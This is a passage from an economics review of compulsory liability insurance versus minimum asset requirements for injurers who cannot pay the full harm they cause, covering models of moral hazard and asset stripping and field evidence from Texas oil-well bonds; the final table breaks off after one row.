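That agreement assumes that injurers are always held liable. If victims of pollution can trace only half of cases to the company responsible, its insurer pays in only half of them, so a fair premium covers only half of the expected harm. Even a fully insured company then takes too little care.

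Affordability is less of a problem for firms because their gains are money, which they may be able to borrow against. If they can, any firm whose activity is worth its risk could pay for full coverage out of the proceeds, even if it is short of cash now. Shavell concludes that full compulsory insurance is desirable for such firms if insurers can see how much care they take. But lenders have to believe in the profits, so a firm whose profits are large but uncertain and years away may be no better able to buy insurance than a driver who cannot afford car insurance.

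### Faure's conditions for making insurance compulsory

Shavell's model assumes a working insurance market. Faure (2006), in *Economic Criteria for Compulsory Insurance*, asks what conditions that market must meet before a government should make insurance compulsory. He regards injurers' inability to pay as the main economic reason for a mandate. Drivers and others may also underestimate the risk of being held liable, but he thinks the state should first try to inform them.

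Faure's most important condition is that insurers can control how careful their customers are, and he warns that legislators often make this harder. They may forbid deductibles, the part of each loss that the customer pays, which forces the insurer to rely entirely on monitoring. They also tend to stop insurers from refusing to pay victims because of a customer's misconduct. Even if a policy excludes accidents caused by breaking safety regulations, for example, an insurer under compulsory insurance usually has to compensate the victim and then try to recover the money from its customer.

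This weakens the arrangement that Shavell described, in which an insurer learns about care after an accident and refuses to pay for a careless customer. A right to recover the money from the customer is worth little if the customer could not have paid the victim. When lawmakers protect victims in this way, the favourable results probably hold only if insurers can see care before the accident. Whether they do so in practice is disputed. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that both sides can now point to documented cases, some in which insurers reduced harm on balance and others in which they failed to.

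Faure's other conditions concern supply. The market should be competitive, because an insurer with a monopoly has less reason to match each premium to the customer's behaviour. Such an insurer also has a motive to lobby for a mandate, which would guarantee it customers. Coverage must also be available. Germany's Environmental Liability Act of 1990 required owners of dangerous installations to have insurance or another financial guarantee, and Faure says that relying on insurers to be willing to provide this coverage seems to have caused problems. The American Oil Pollution Act of the same year also required proof of financial security, and new kinds of coverage came onto the market in response. Faure suggests that the American insurance market did better because it was more competitive.

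Compulsory insurance in effect lets insurers decide who may operate. In Shavell's model this is harmless, since competing insurers will cover anyone who pays a fair premium. It is more worrying when there are only a few insurers and they can refuse applicants. Faure nevertheless opposes making insurers accept everyone, because the threat of refusal is one of their main ways of getting customers to be careful.

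He prefers a more flexible system. The law would require some form of financial security, and the authority that licenses the activity would decide, case by case, how much is needed and whether a deposit, a guarantee or an insurance policy is acceptable. A draft environmental decree in Flanders took this approach. Such a system makes the government less dependent on insurers, but the authority has to estimate the damage each applicant might cause. If it knows less about an applicant's precautions than an insurer would, as Shavell assumes, it may require too much or too little security. A deposit, like an asset requirement, can also exclude people who could have afforded a premium.

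## The theory of compulsory insurance when insurers cannot see precautions

An insurer that cannot see how careful its customers are cannot charge careful customers less. Shavell's 2005 article models this case by changing only the assumption that insurers can observe care. Insurers still compete, have no running costs and know what each customer owns, so the premium still equals the expected payout, p(x)c. But x is now the care the insurer expects given the customer's assets and coverage, so a customer who takes more care than that reduces the risk without reducing the premium.

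Economists call the resulting loss of care moral hazard. It comes from either the coverage or the premium, depending on how large the customer's assets are relative to the harm.

### Less to lose

Suppose a person with assets of $200,000 might cause harm of $100,000. An accident would cost this person $100,000 without insurance but only $20,000 with $80,000 of coverage. A precaution that cuts the risk by one percentage point therefore saves the uninsured person $1,000 in expected liability and the insured person $200. This is ordinary moral hazard, which arises because the insurer pays part of what the injurer would otherwise pay.

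Now suppose that the same person might cause harm of $1,000,000. Without insurance, an accident takes the whole $200,000. With $500,000 of coverage it still takes everything, because half a million dollars of liability remains, so the coverage does not reduce the person's loss. The premium does. If the policy costs $30,000, the person has only $170,000 left to lose, and the precaution is worth $1,700 instead of $2,000. Shavell calls this premium-related moral hazard. It is essentially the effect that Pitchford found in lending, with loan interest in place of the premium. (In a 2001 reply to critics, Pitchford accepted that creditors' bargaining power softens the effect.)

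In these figures, the premium weakens the motive to take care by 15%, while ordinary moral hazard weakens it by 80%. The premium's effect is larger when it takes a larger share of the buyer's assets.

One expression covers both cases. After an accident, the insurer pays c and the injurer still owes h − c. The injurer has y − π left, having paid the premium, and loses whichever amount is smaller:

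min(y − π, h − c).

An uninsured injurer with assets y who causes harm h loses min(y, h). Insurance reduces both terms, since the premium is paid out of y and the coverage is subtracted from h. An insured injurer therefore always has less to lose and takes less care (Claim 4 in the article). Because care without insurance was no higher than the social optimum, this raises the total cost of the activity to society.

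### Insuring the whole harm or only the gap

How much care falls depends on how much coverage the law requires. In the 1986 article, Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million whose nuclear plant could cause $1 billion of harm. If the law requires a $1 billion policy, h − c is zero and the company loses nothing in an accident. It might then skip extra safety inspections or better staff training if these would not affect its premium or its claim. Without insurance, it would have $200 million at risk, which might be enough to make both worth paying for. The article proves more generally that compulsory full coverage eliminates care when insurers cannot see it.

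The usual rule, y − π + c ≥ z, is less demanding because the company can count its own money toward the requirement. If the risk of an accident is 1% and z is $1 billion, the company needs about $808 million of coverage, which costs $8 million. It would still lose its remaining $192 million in an accident, so it would have almost as much reason to be careful as if it had no insurance, and victims could collect the full $1 billion.

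Gómez (2000), in *Cars and Accidents (II)*, draws the same distinction for Spanish drivers. In theory, requiring coverage only for the gap between the largest possible harm and the driver's own means is always better than requiring it for the whole harm, but it would cost more to run, presumably because someone would have to check what each driver owns. Spanish law makes every owner insure up to a set limit. Citing Polborn, Gómez suggests that insuring only the gap need not reduce care when every accident causes the same harm, but Shavell's premium effect implies that care would still fall, though perhaps only slightly.

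### What buyers do under the usual rule

This section again assumes that z is no higher than the harm. As before, parties that own at least z buy no coverage (Claim 5), and those that own less buy the minimum (Claim 6). Moral hazard gives both groups a further reason to avoid insurance. A risk-neutral party that could pay for the whole harm was indifferent to buying a policy when insurers could see care, but is now worse off with one, because the policy would make it careless and the insurer would charge for that in advance.

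A party that buys the minimum loses everything it has left if an accident happens. With the premium already spent, it chooses care to minimise

x + p(x)(y − π).

To see what taking part costs the buyer altogether, add the premium, π = p(x)c:

x + p(x)c + p(x)(y − π) = x + p(x)z.

This formula is the same as when insurers could see care. In that case, the buyer chose x to minimize the whole sum, because care also reduced the premium. Now the buyer considers only the y − π that it might lose itself. It takes less care than it would without insurance, yet it pays for expected harm up to z (Claim 7). Compulsory insurance can therefore improve the decision to take part while making care worse.

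The person in the earlier example has $100,000, a 1% risk of causing $1,000,000 of harm, and $500,000 of coverage that costs $5,000. A safety device that cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point was worth nearly $600 to this person when the insurer could see it. If the insurer cannot see it, the device is worth $95, slightly less than the $100 it is worth to someone uninsured. This person's expected cost of taking part without the device is still nearly $6,000, compared with $1,000 for someone uninsured.

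The poorest buyers lose the largest share of their motive to take care. Suppose z is 100 and the risk is 10%. A buyer with assets of 90 pays a premium of 1.11 and still has 88.89 to lose. A buyer with assets of 20 pays 8.89 and has only 11.11 left to lose. If insurers could see care, both buyers would take the same precautions. When insurers cannot see care, raising z also reduces it, because every buyer pays a higher premium and has less left to lose.

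Fewer people can afford to comply, too. Anyone who must spend all their assets on the premium has nothing left to lose and takes no care, so the insurer bases the premium on p(0), the risk without care. In the two-wealth example, where the risk is 15% without care and 10% with it, a party needs assets of 15 to meet a requirement of 100, compared with 10 if the insurer could see its precautions.

### Where insurance still wins

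When insurers can see how much care buyers take, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement. When they cannot, either can be better, according to Proposition 5 in the article. Insurance then makes buyers less careful, but it also makes them pay for more of the harm they are expected to cause. An asset requirement has neither effect on the people who meet it.

Some asset requirement is worthwhile whenever the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm without care, because a small one excludes people with nothing. This test does not work for compulsory insurance. A small insurance requirement also excludes people with nothing, but it requires people who own slightly more to buy policies, and they then take less care. The loss from their reduced care can outweigh the benefit of the exclusion.

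Insurance does best when care has little effect on the risk. In the fixed-risk example, care has no effect, and the activity carries a 10% risk of causing a harm of 100. Two-thirds of people gain 5 from the activity, and the rest gain 15. The best asset requirement is 50. Among people who meet it, only those who gain 15 take part, as they should, but it also bars everyone with less than 50, whatever they would gain.

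With an insurance requirement of 100, anyone with assets of at least 10 can take part, at an expected cost of 10. People who gain 5 stay out. Those who gain 15 and have assets between 10 and 50 can now take part, and each adds 5 to welfare. Nothing offsets this benefit, because there is no care for moral hazard to reduce.

Suppose that assets are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Average welfare is then 0.83 under the asset requirement and 1.5 under the insurance requirement, out of a possible 1.67. An insurance requirement of 51 would do slightly better. Taking part would cost 5.1, just enough to deter people who gain 5, and anyone with assets of at least 5.1 could take part. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance remains better if care affects the risk a little.

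### Where the asset requirement wins

The two-wealth example, in which people gain 5 or 13 and care costs 2.49, gives the opposite result. When insurers could see care, a requirement of 100 achieved the ideal average welfare of 0.26. The results when insurers cannot see care are as follows.

| Insurance requirement | People with assets of 20 | People with assets of 50 | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
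| 20 | All take part, without care | Those who gain 13 take part, with care | −2.87 |
| 50 | Those who gain 13 take part, without care | Those who gain 13 take part, with care | −0.37 |
| 60 | Those who gain 13 take part, without care | Those who gain 13 take part, without care | −1.00 |
| 90 | Nobody takes part | Nobody takes part | 0 |

An asset requirement of 50 achieves 0.13, more than any of these.

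With a requirement of 20, nobody has to buy insurance, so the outcome is the same as with no rule. With a requirement of 50, people with assets of 20 have to buy it, and their expected cost rises from 3 to 7.5. This deters those who gain 5 from the activity. Those who gain 13 still take part, although the activity costs society 15 when done without care.

Raising the requirement to 60 makes things worse, because people with assets of 50 now need insurance as well. They pay a premium of 1.76 and have 48.24 left to lose. Care would save them 2.41, slightly less than it costs, so they stop taking it. They would prefer to take care if the insurer could verify it, because their total expected cost would be 8.49 instead of 9. But the insurer gives no discount for a promise it cannot verify.

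Above about 86.7, taking part costs more than 13 and everyone stays out. The best insurance requirement in this example therefore shuts the activity down. The only difference from the version that reached the ideal is that the insurer can no longer see how much care people take.

The example depends on a very small margin, though. People with assets of 50 would save 2.50 by taking care that costs 2.49, so a premium of just over 0.2 is enough to make them stop taking care. If care cost 2 instead, they would keep taking it under an insurance requirement of 100, while people with assets of 20 would stay out of the activity. The two remedies would then produce equal welfare. The example proves that insurance can do worse than a minimum asset requirement, but it doesn't show much about how often that would happen.

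### Requiring full coverage

According to Remark 2 in the article, the natural rule of setting z equal to the harm can also be better or worse than the best asset requirement. It is better in the fixed-risk example. It is likely to be worse when nearly everyone's gain from the activity exceeds the expected harm even without care, because then hardly anyone needs deterring.

Suppose, for instance, that harm and care are as in the two-wealth example, but everyone gains 30 and has assets of either 10 or 50. The best asset requirement is zero, under which everyone takes part but only those with 50 take care. Under a full insurance requirement, people with 10 cannot afford the premium, and society loses the 15 that each contributed. People with 50 can afford it but stop taking care, which costs society another 2.51 per person. If insurers could see care, the same rule would be an improvement,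 because people with 10 could just afford the lower premium and would become careful.

Shavell notes that even a firm that can borrow the premium may take less care once insured, so an asset requirement may again be better than requiring full coverage.

In Pitchford's model, by comparison, partial lender liability and a capital requirement work equally well. Making a lender partly liable is much like requiring the firm to buy insurance from an insurer that cannot see its precautions. Shavell attributes the equal results to lender liability helping in that model only by getting owners to put more capital into the firm, which a capital requirement can do directly. In his own model, insurance can also discourage people from engaging in an activity that is not worth its risk.

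### Policy terms that can restore care

Most insurers can observe some signs of how careful a customer is. In *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem*, Logue (1994) distinguishes feature rating, which bases premiums on how safe a customer's activities are, from experience rating, which bases them on past losses. Insurers can also leave part of the loss with the customer or investigate after an accident. How well each method works on a customer with few assets depends on what that customer stands to lose by being careless.

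When insurers cannot see precautions, people who choose their own insurance often leave part of the loss uncovered, for example through a deductible, because this gives them a reason to take care and so lowers their premium. In an example from Shavell's 2000 article, a $1,000 precaution reduces the risk of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. A fully insured person would not take the precaution, so full coverage costs $10,000. Someone with $60,000 of coverage would take it, because they bear the other $40,000 and the precaution reduces their expected loss by $1,200. The insurer can anticipate this and charge only $4,200. A moderately risk-averse person with $150,000 is better off with the smaller policy, by the equivalent of about $1,800.

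The same policy does not work for a person who owns $20,000. This person cannot pay $40,000 after an accident, so the most they can lose is what they have left after paying the premium. The insurer expects them not to take the precaution and charges $6,000, which leaves them with $14,000. The precaution costs $1,000 but would reduce their expected loss by only $420, so they do not take it. In general, a deductible cannot make a party that owns less than the harm more careful than it would be without insurance, because paying the premium leaves it with less to lose.

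An exclusion is more powerful because it distinguishes careful customers from careless ones. Suppose that, in the two-wealth example, an insurer pays for the whole harm if it finds that the customer took care and pays nothing otherwise. Careful customers lose nothing in an accident, while careless ones have a 15% chance of losing everything they have left. Care that costs 2.49 is worthwhile for anyone with more than 16.6 left after paying the premium. If customers would lose everything in an accident whether or not they took care, care would lower the chance of that loss by only five percentage points, and it would be worthwhile only for those with more than 49.8 left. A negligence rule improves care for the same reason. A person who owns 20 and pays 10 for the policy still has only 10 left, which is too little to make care worthwhile.

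Customers may want such exclusions themselves. Shavell expects policies to exclude deliberate choices, such as a company's decision to ignore a safety regulation. The company can avoid that choice, so the exclusion lowers its premium without exposing it to a risk it cannot control. A driver who swerves while sneezing has no such control, and a policy that excluded such lapses would defeat much of the purpose of insurance.

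Spanish car insurers may have to pay a drunk driver's victim but may then be entitled to recover the money from the driver. A driver with enough money to be worth suing therefore faces the same threat as if the policy excluded drunk driving.

Insurance terms that affect customers before an accident do not depend on their having assets left afterwards, so a premium discount for safety equipment is worth as much to a poor customer as to a rich one. But the insurer must be able to check the equipment, and Gómez thinks this is feasible mainly for fixed investments that the owner cannot easily remove or disable, such as an anti-pollution filter. It is not feasible for the way people drive. The 1986 article similarly distinguishes safety devices, which insurers may be able to verify cheaply, from the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which they may not. Insurance could therefore encourage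 a firm to install better equipment while weakening its reasons to train the people who use it.

Faure wants insurers to keep the power to refuse coverage. The threat of refusal works even on someone with no assets, who can still lose the gain from the activity that requires insurance. But the insurer needs some sign of carelessness to act on, such as a failed inspection or a bad accident record.

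Experience rating, which bases premiums on accident records, can preserve some incentive to take care even when a policy covers the whole harm, but the premium increases may have to be large. Because the $1,000 precaution in the example lowers the chance of a claim by only three percentage points, a claim would have to raise the customer's future premiums by more than $33,000 in total to make the precaution worthwhile. A customer facing such an increase might stop driving, or might drive without insurance if the penalties are weak. A firm bankrupted by an accident will not pay next year's premium.

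Accident records are also less useful to insurers when accidents are rare. Gómez considers them better for predicting workplace accidents than for predicting unusual events or accidents in activities that are dangerous even with proper care. A company whose only possible accident would be a catastrophe may have a perfect record until it happens, whatever its precautions. For such companies, inspections before an accident seem the most promising of these methods.

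### Forbidding liability insurance

If liability insurance can make injurers careless, the state could forbid it. According to the legal scholar André Tunc, whom Shavell cites, people at the start of the nineteenth century would have regarded such insurance as immoral, and objections in some European countries lasted into the twentieth. The Soviet Union banned it, apparently for fear that it would weaken deterrence. Elsewhere it became normal, and in the United States in 1990, insurers made about 93% of all liability payments. American law still prevents people from insuring against criminal fines and some civil penalties, and it may also rule out coverage for punitive damages and many intentional harms.

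Shavell sees no case for banning liability insurance when injurers can pay in full. Under strict liability, they compensate victims for the whole loss, so victims are no worse off even if insurance makes accidents more common. Injurers who dislike risk are better off with the coverage they choose, even when insurers cannot see how careful they are. The argument assumes that damages fully compensate victims. Gómez doubts this for Spain, where damages are clearly too low, and points out that nobody is indifferent to a higher risk of being killed.

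The case for banning liability insurance is stronger when injurers cannot pay and insurers cannot see how careful they are. A person with $20,000 who buys $25,000 of coverage against liabilities of up to $100,000 would be more careful if the state banned the policy, because the whole $20,000 would again be at risk.

However, a ban on insurance affects only people who would otherwise have bought it. It does not make the poorest people more careful, because even those who dislike risk would not have insured. Shavell shows that the level of assets at which people start to insure is higher when insurers cannot see care, so a ban mainly affects people who own a substantial part of what they might owe.

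The people it does affect bear more risk, and some will give up the activity. That helps if most of them should not have been taking part, but too many people might quit. Shavell suggests, for example, that too few teenagers might drive if nobody could insure them. People who continue may also spend more on precautions than the precautions are worth because they are afraid of losing everything.

Gómez would keep car insurance and use fines and criminal penalties to punish dangerous driving. Drivers could still transfer the risk of an unlucky accident to an insurer, and the penalties would restore some of the lost motive to take care. This requires the police or the courts to observe at least some carelessness, and drunk driving is easier to observe than inattention. It also requires that drivers be unable to insure against the penalties, and Gómez accepts a ban on such insurance.

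Shavell likewise conjectures that bans on insurance make most sense for crime. Offenders often own little and often escape punishment, and an insurer is unlikely to foresee a crime and adjust the premium. Injurers can also escape liability outside criminal law, as when victims cannot trace pollution to its source. Full compulsory coverage does not solve that problem even when insurers can see care, so forbidding insurance could be better than requiring it in such cases.

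## Models that change the ranking

Shavell's model fits precautions that make accidents less likely but no less harmful, such as an airline pilot's care in avoiding a crash. A sprinkler system, by contrast, reduces the damage from fires but not how often they start. Kim and Koh compare asset and insurance requirements for precautions like sprinklers and find that some of Shavell's advice to regulators does not hold for them.

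### When care makes accidents smaller

Kim and Koh study a version in which the probability of an accident, p, is fixed and the harm, h(x), falls as a party takes more care, x. Suppose p is 10%, and an accident causes harm of 100 without care or 50 if the party has spent 2 on care. Care is worthwhile because it lowers the total cost to society from 10 to 7.

A party with assets of 60 could pay for the whole accident if it took care. It would then expect to pay 5 in damages, which with the cost of care makes 7. Without care, an accident would bankrupt it, but a 10% chance of losing 60 costs it only 6, so it takes no care. Care becomes the cheaper choice only when assets reach 70. The general formula for this threshold is

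h(x*) + x*/p,

which in the example is 50 + 2/0.1.

Parties below the threshold take no care. In Shavell's model even a poor party takes a little care, because care reduces its chance of losing what it has. In this model, a party that an accident would bankrupt loses the same amount with the same probability whatever it does, so care gains it nothing. A party that means to stay solvent pays for all the harm, so it takes full care, x*. This all-or-nothing result goes back to Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2005), *Judgment proofness under four different precaution technologies*. The working paper of the same title, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), adds that a negligence rule lowers the threshold to x*/p, or 20 in the example, because a careful party then owes nothing.

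Under strict liability, everyone with assets below 70 costs society 10 by taking part. The state should bar a group if its participants gain less than that on average. If gains are spread evenly between 0 and 15, people with assets of 50 take part when they gain more than 5. Participants in that group therefore gain 10 on average, and the best asset requirement, a*, is 50. If gains are spread evenly between 0 and 12, even participants with assets just below 70 gain only about 9.5 on average. The best requirement is then 70, which bars everyone who would be judgment-proof after an accident.

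Shavell's reason for always requiring less than the harm fails here, because a party with assets of 69 is as careless as one with nothing. Kim and Koh show that if careful operators cause accidents of $1 million, the best requirement may be more than $1 million. An asset requirement could also improve care if owners could add capital. For example, a firm with 60 that raised another 10 to meet a requirement of 70 would become careful.

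Compulsory insurance does even better in Kim and Koh's analysis. With an insurance requirement, z, of 70, a party needs assets of only 7 to participate, and everyone who complies takes full care. When gains range from 0 to 12, participants gain between 7 and 12 and cost society 7, so each contributes a net gain of 2.5 on average. The asset requirement of 70 would exclude everyone with assets between 7 and 70.

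The exact level of z matters a great deal. With a requirement of 69, an insured party expects to pay 6.9 if careless and 7 if careful, so everyone with assets below 70 stops taking care. Each of them who takes part then costs society about 0.55 more than they gain. A requirement of 75 would exclude only the few people with assets between 7 and 7.5. A regulator unsure of the threshold should therefore risk setting the requirement too high rather than too low.

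### Whether moral hazard really disappears

Kim and Koh say that insurance creates no moral hazard in their model because the probability of an accident is fixed. That is true only if the insurer pays the agreed sum whatever the size of the harm. Their proof assumes this, since an insured party in it can keep any coverage that exceeds the harm. An ordinary liability policy, however, pays what the policyholder owes, up to a limit.

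A party with assets of 20 under the requirement of 70 buys coverage of 55.56 for a premium of 5.56, which leaves it with 14.44. If it takes care, an accident causes harm of 50. In the model the insurer still pays 55.56, and the party keeps the extra 5.56. This reward, together with the 14.44 it avoids losing, makes care just worth its cost of 2. Under an ordinary policy the insurer pays only 50, so the party gets no reward. Care then saves it a 10% chance of losing 14.44. That is worth 1.44, less than the cost of care, so the party takes no care.

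The same applies to everyone with assets below 25, because they have to buy more than 50 of coverage. Richer buyers remain careful because their policies would fall slightly short of covering even a careful party's accident, so they would pay for the extra harm themselves until their money ran out.

With gains from 0 to 12, the careless buyers who take part gain 9.5 on average and cost society 10. If most people had assets between 7 and 25, an insurance requirement of 70 would do worse than an asset requirement of 70. The state could avoid this by raising the insurance requirement to 100. Those buyers would still be careless, but they would expect to pay the full 10, so only those who gained more than 10 would take part. In this example, insurance keeps its advantage, but only if the requirement is higher than the one Kim and Koh's formula gives.

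Few activities fit either model exactly. A driver who slows down, for example, makes a crash both less likely and less severe. In such cases, according to Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, care rises gradually with the injurer's assets, then jumps to the ideal level once those assets are large enough. Ships carry navigation equipment to prevent wrecks and lifeboats to limit deaths, and a shipowner who could not pay for a disaster may choose the wrong mix of the two.

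Suppose that lifeboats cost 2 and cut the harm from a wreck from 100 to 50, while a better navigation device costs 0.55 and cuts the risk of a wreck from 10% to 9%. A ship with lifeboats does not need the device, which would prevent only 0.5 of expected harm. But an owner with assets of 60 buys the device and leaves out the lifeboats. Lifeboats would reduce his loss in a wreck only from 60 to 50, which is worth 1 to him at a 10% risk, less than they cost. The device is worth 0.6, because it takes one percentage point off the risk of losing 60. His choice raises the total cost to society from 7 to 9.55. An insurer that rewarded only accident prevention would not correct this, because lifeboats do not make a wreck less likely.

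### When care costs money

Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, studied precautions that the injurer has to buy, unlike the effort in Shavell's model. An injurer with assets of y who spends x on care has only y − x left to lose, so it minimises

x + p(x)(y − x).

A dollar of care therefore costs this injurer only 1 − p(x) dollars. Miceli and Segerson (2002) explain in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* that the victim in effect subsidises the precaution, and that the subsidy can be large enough to make the injurer too careful.

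Suppose the harm is 100 and a precaution costing 11 cuts the risk from 50% to 40%. The precaution costs more than the 10 of expected harm it prevents, but an injurer with assets of exactly 100 still buys it. Without the precaution, the injurer expects to lose 50. With it, the injurer spends 11 and has a 40% chance of losing the remaining 89, for an expected total of 46.6. The victim, who would have collected 100 after an accident, now collects 89. The injurer would pay up to 16.67 for the same reduction in risk.

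An injurer with assets of 200 can pay the full 100 with or without the precaution, so it gets no subsidy and makes the right choice. Care can therefore fall as assets rise. Beard found that victims' welfare need not rise with the injurer's wealth either. This weakens the argument that asset requirements exclude the least careful people, but the argument partly holds because people with very little money cannot buy much care and still take too little.

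Shavell notes that the subsidy matters less when accidents are rarer. If the precaution cuts the risk from 1% to 0.9%, it prevents 0.1 of expected harm. An injurer with assets of 100 would pay at most 0.101 for it, and one with assets of 50 would pay at most about 0.05.

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006) show, however, that the shipowner can overspend on navigation even when wrecks are very unlikely, because this overspending comes from neglecting lifeboats and doesn't require a subsidy. They also show that injurers never spend too much on precautions that only limit the harm.

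Lawsuits also cost money, which affects very poor injurers most. In Miceli and Segerson's model, an injurer pays its own lawyers before the victim receives anything. If a trial would cost each side 10, nobody sues an injurer with assets below 20, however much harm it did, so it takes no care. An injurer with 22 can make itself not worth suing by spending 2 on precautions. An asset requirement would therefore deter no one unless it exceeded the combined cost of a trial. A liability policy also provides money that the victim can sue to recover.

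### When owners put assets out of reach

Both remedies depend on what a party owns, and owners can change that. Che and Spier cite a 2003 survey of people with more than $1 million in personal assets, in which 35% had adopted a plan to protect those assets from claims, up from 17% in 2000. A company can also sell its future income to investors for cash today. Victims could seize that cash, as Che and Spier note in an earlier draft, so the sale hurts them only once the company has paid the cash out in dividends or salaries. A victim left permanently disabled by a New York taxi accident in 1992 won $3.2 million from a jury but settled for $132,000.

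Che and Spier show that paying accident victims before lenders can make accidents more likely. In their taxi example, an owner who borrows $300 to buy a medallion takes care, at a cost of $18, because it halves a 20% risk of losing the other $200. The owner has that much to lose only because the lender, which has first claim on the firm's assets, is sure to be repaid and so charges no interest.

If victims are paid first, the lender loses its whole loan in an accident. Even if it expected the owner to be careful, it would ask for $333 back. The owner would then have only $167 to lose, and care would save $16.70, which is less than it costs. The higher interest weakens the motive to take care the same way an insurance premium does.

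Putting victims first does stop owners from borrowing more than the business needs and taking the cash out, so in Che and Spier's model it is still better than having no rule. Their proposed limit on lenders' priority also stops this, while keeping interest low, and the limit does not have to be exact. If it is too low, care is still better than when all lenders come after victims, and if it is somewhat too high, care is still better than with no limit. But victims would collect less after an accident, $200 in the example compared with $500 if they came first.

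Che and Spier doubt that compulsory insurance can solve the problem. Preventing taxi accidents requires hiring careful drivers and watching how they drive, and Che and Spier think insurers usually lack the expertise to do this. If the insurer cannot do it, an owner with partial coverage still has a reason to move the remaining assets out of reach, while an owner with full coverage no longer needs to hide assets but has no reason to be careful. New York City nevertheless raised its insurance requirements and fines for taxis after the accidents of the 1990s, and made licences easier to revoke.

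Compulsory insurance works better than an asset requirement when owners strip their firms, even if neither makes them careful. Suppose that an accident would cause harm of 100 and the risk is 10%. If a firm with assets of 50 meets an asset requirement of 50 and then pays everything out to its owner, the victim gets nothing and the activity costs the owner nothing. Under an insurance requirement of 100, the firm would have to buy coverage of 55.56 for a premium of 5.56. The victim could still collect the 55.56 after the owner stripped the firm, and the premium would deter people who gain less than 5.56 from the activity. So the easier it is to strip a firm after it gets its licence, the stronger the case for insurance, unless the state can keep checking the firm's assets.

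### Making lenders and parent companies pay

The state could also make a richer party pay for the harm that the injurer cannot. Lenders are an obvious choice, since banks have money and most firms borrow. But a lender that has to pay for its borrower's accidents is effectively the borrower's insurer.

In the taxi example, suppose the lender must pay whatever part of the $1,000 of harm the owner cannot. If the lender can verify that the owner takes care, it asks for $389 back on a $300 loan. The owner then expects to make $82 after paying for care, which is exactly what the business is worth to society. If the lender cannot verify care, the owner has too little at stake to take it, so the lender has to assume a 20% risk of harm and ask for $500, which is all the firm will have. The owner then makes nothing and has no reason to start the business, even though it would have been worthwhile with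 care.

A fully insured owner would face the same two outcomes. The premium would be $100 if the insurer could verify care, leaving the owner with $82, and $200 if it could not, leaving the owner with nothing.

In *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (1997), Boyer and Laffont concluded that making banks fully liable gives the right result if banks know what their borrowers are doing, because the bank will demand care as a condition of the loan. If banks do not know, full liability stops too many worthwhile projects and still leaves care too low, so banks should pay for only part of the harm, as Pitchford had concluded.

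The details of partial liability depend on which terms loan contracts can include. Che and Spier point out that Pitchford's version works only if the repayment can vary with the harm, which they regard as uncommon. They would instead make a lender liable only for the amount it lent above their proposed limit. They also report that some of Pitchford's main results disappear in a model by Lewis and Sappington (2001) that gives the lender more ways to control the firm. Balkenborg (2001) found that the results may also change when the lender has bargaining power and takes part of the profit.

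A bank is well placed to notice that a borrower is taking on more debt or paying out its cash, but it may know little about how the borrower trains its drivers. Good information also does not help if the bank is not liable. Che and Spier argue that a well-informed lender will then help the firm protect its profits, including from accident victims. Firms could also avoid borrowing from liable banks by selling bonds to many small investors, who would be impractical to sue.

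Parent companies often know more about precautions, and a parent that runs its subsidiary from day to day can both see and control them. Making that parent liable in effect adds its assets to the subsidiary's. In the sprinkler example, a subsidiary with assets of 60 would install the system if its parent had another 10 at stake. Courts have been reluctant to make owners liable in this way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided a fleet among separate corporations, and the court refused to hold him personally liable merely because each corporation had so little capital.

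The argument does not extend to outside shareholders who play no part in running the firm. If they might have to pay for accidents, they will ask for a larger share of the company for their investment. That leaves the founder, who decides how careful to be, with a smaller share and therefore less to lose from an accident.

Holding parent companies and business partners liable can also change who does the dangerous work. Che and Spier cite Boyd and Ingberman (1997) for the argument that such liability distorts investment and the pattern of business transactions. After an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, for example, the French company Elf Aquitaine decided to give up ownership of its oil before ships carried it to American refineries.

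## Field studies of bonds, insurance mandates and small firms

### Handing dangerous work to small firms

If companies can avoid liability by giving dangerous work to firms with few assets, small firms should become more common in dangerous industries as liability grows. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this pattern in the United States, studying hazards that cause disease long after exposure. Damages for such diseases can be very large, and the delay gives a company years to put its assets out of reach.

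Suppose a manufacturer worth $100 million needs a task done that may eventually cause $20 million of illness among the workers who do it. If its own employees do the work, the manufacturer stands to lose the whole $20 million. If it contracts the work out to a firm with $500,000 in assets, the workers can collect at most $500,000 from that firm, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill.

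Changes in liability rules in the early 1970s made it more attractive to run risky activities through small corporations with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins linked these changes to substantial shifts in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and they suggested that the practice may be a significant problem. They tested an assumption behind both asset requirements and compulsory insurance, that injurers choose how much they have to lose, but they did not test either remedy.

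The evidence is indirect, because small firms also enter an industry for reasons unrelated to liability. A specialist contractor may do the job better, so moving the work to one could even make it safer. Not all companies exposed to liability shrink. Gormley and Matsa (2010), in *Growing Out of Trouble*, link a company's response to liability risk with how closely outsiders supervise its managers and how many shares those managers own. A company that responds by growing leaves more for victims to collect, which is the opposite of what Ringleb and Wiggins feared.

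### Texas makes oil producers post bonds

Small firms were already common in the Texas oil and gas industry when the state tightened its rules in 2001. An operator has to plug a well that stops producing, because an unplugged well may leak into groundwater. If the operator goes out of business before plugging it, the well becomes an orphan and the state may have to pay for the clean-up.

The new law required operators to have a bond, a financial company's promise to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the operator does not meet its obligations. A bond works much like liability insurance, except that the issuer can usually demand its money back from the operator. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), issuers set their prices based on an operator's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage.

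Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to study the effects of the bond requirement. The legislature passed the law in June 2001, and each operator had to comply at its next annual licence renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, assigns the renewal months, so operators could not choose a late one. Boomhower could therefore compare operators that already had bonds with similar operators that did not need them yet.

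Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* shows that three-fifths of these businesses took in less than about $250,000 a year, and a fifth took in less than $27,000. The following table gives the share of operators that left the industry, by size. Years run from March to February.

| Size of operator | 2001 | 2002 (bonds phased in) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
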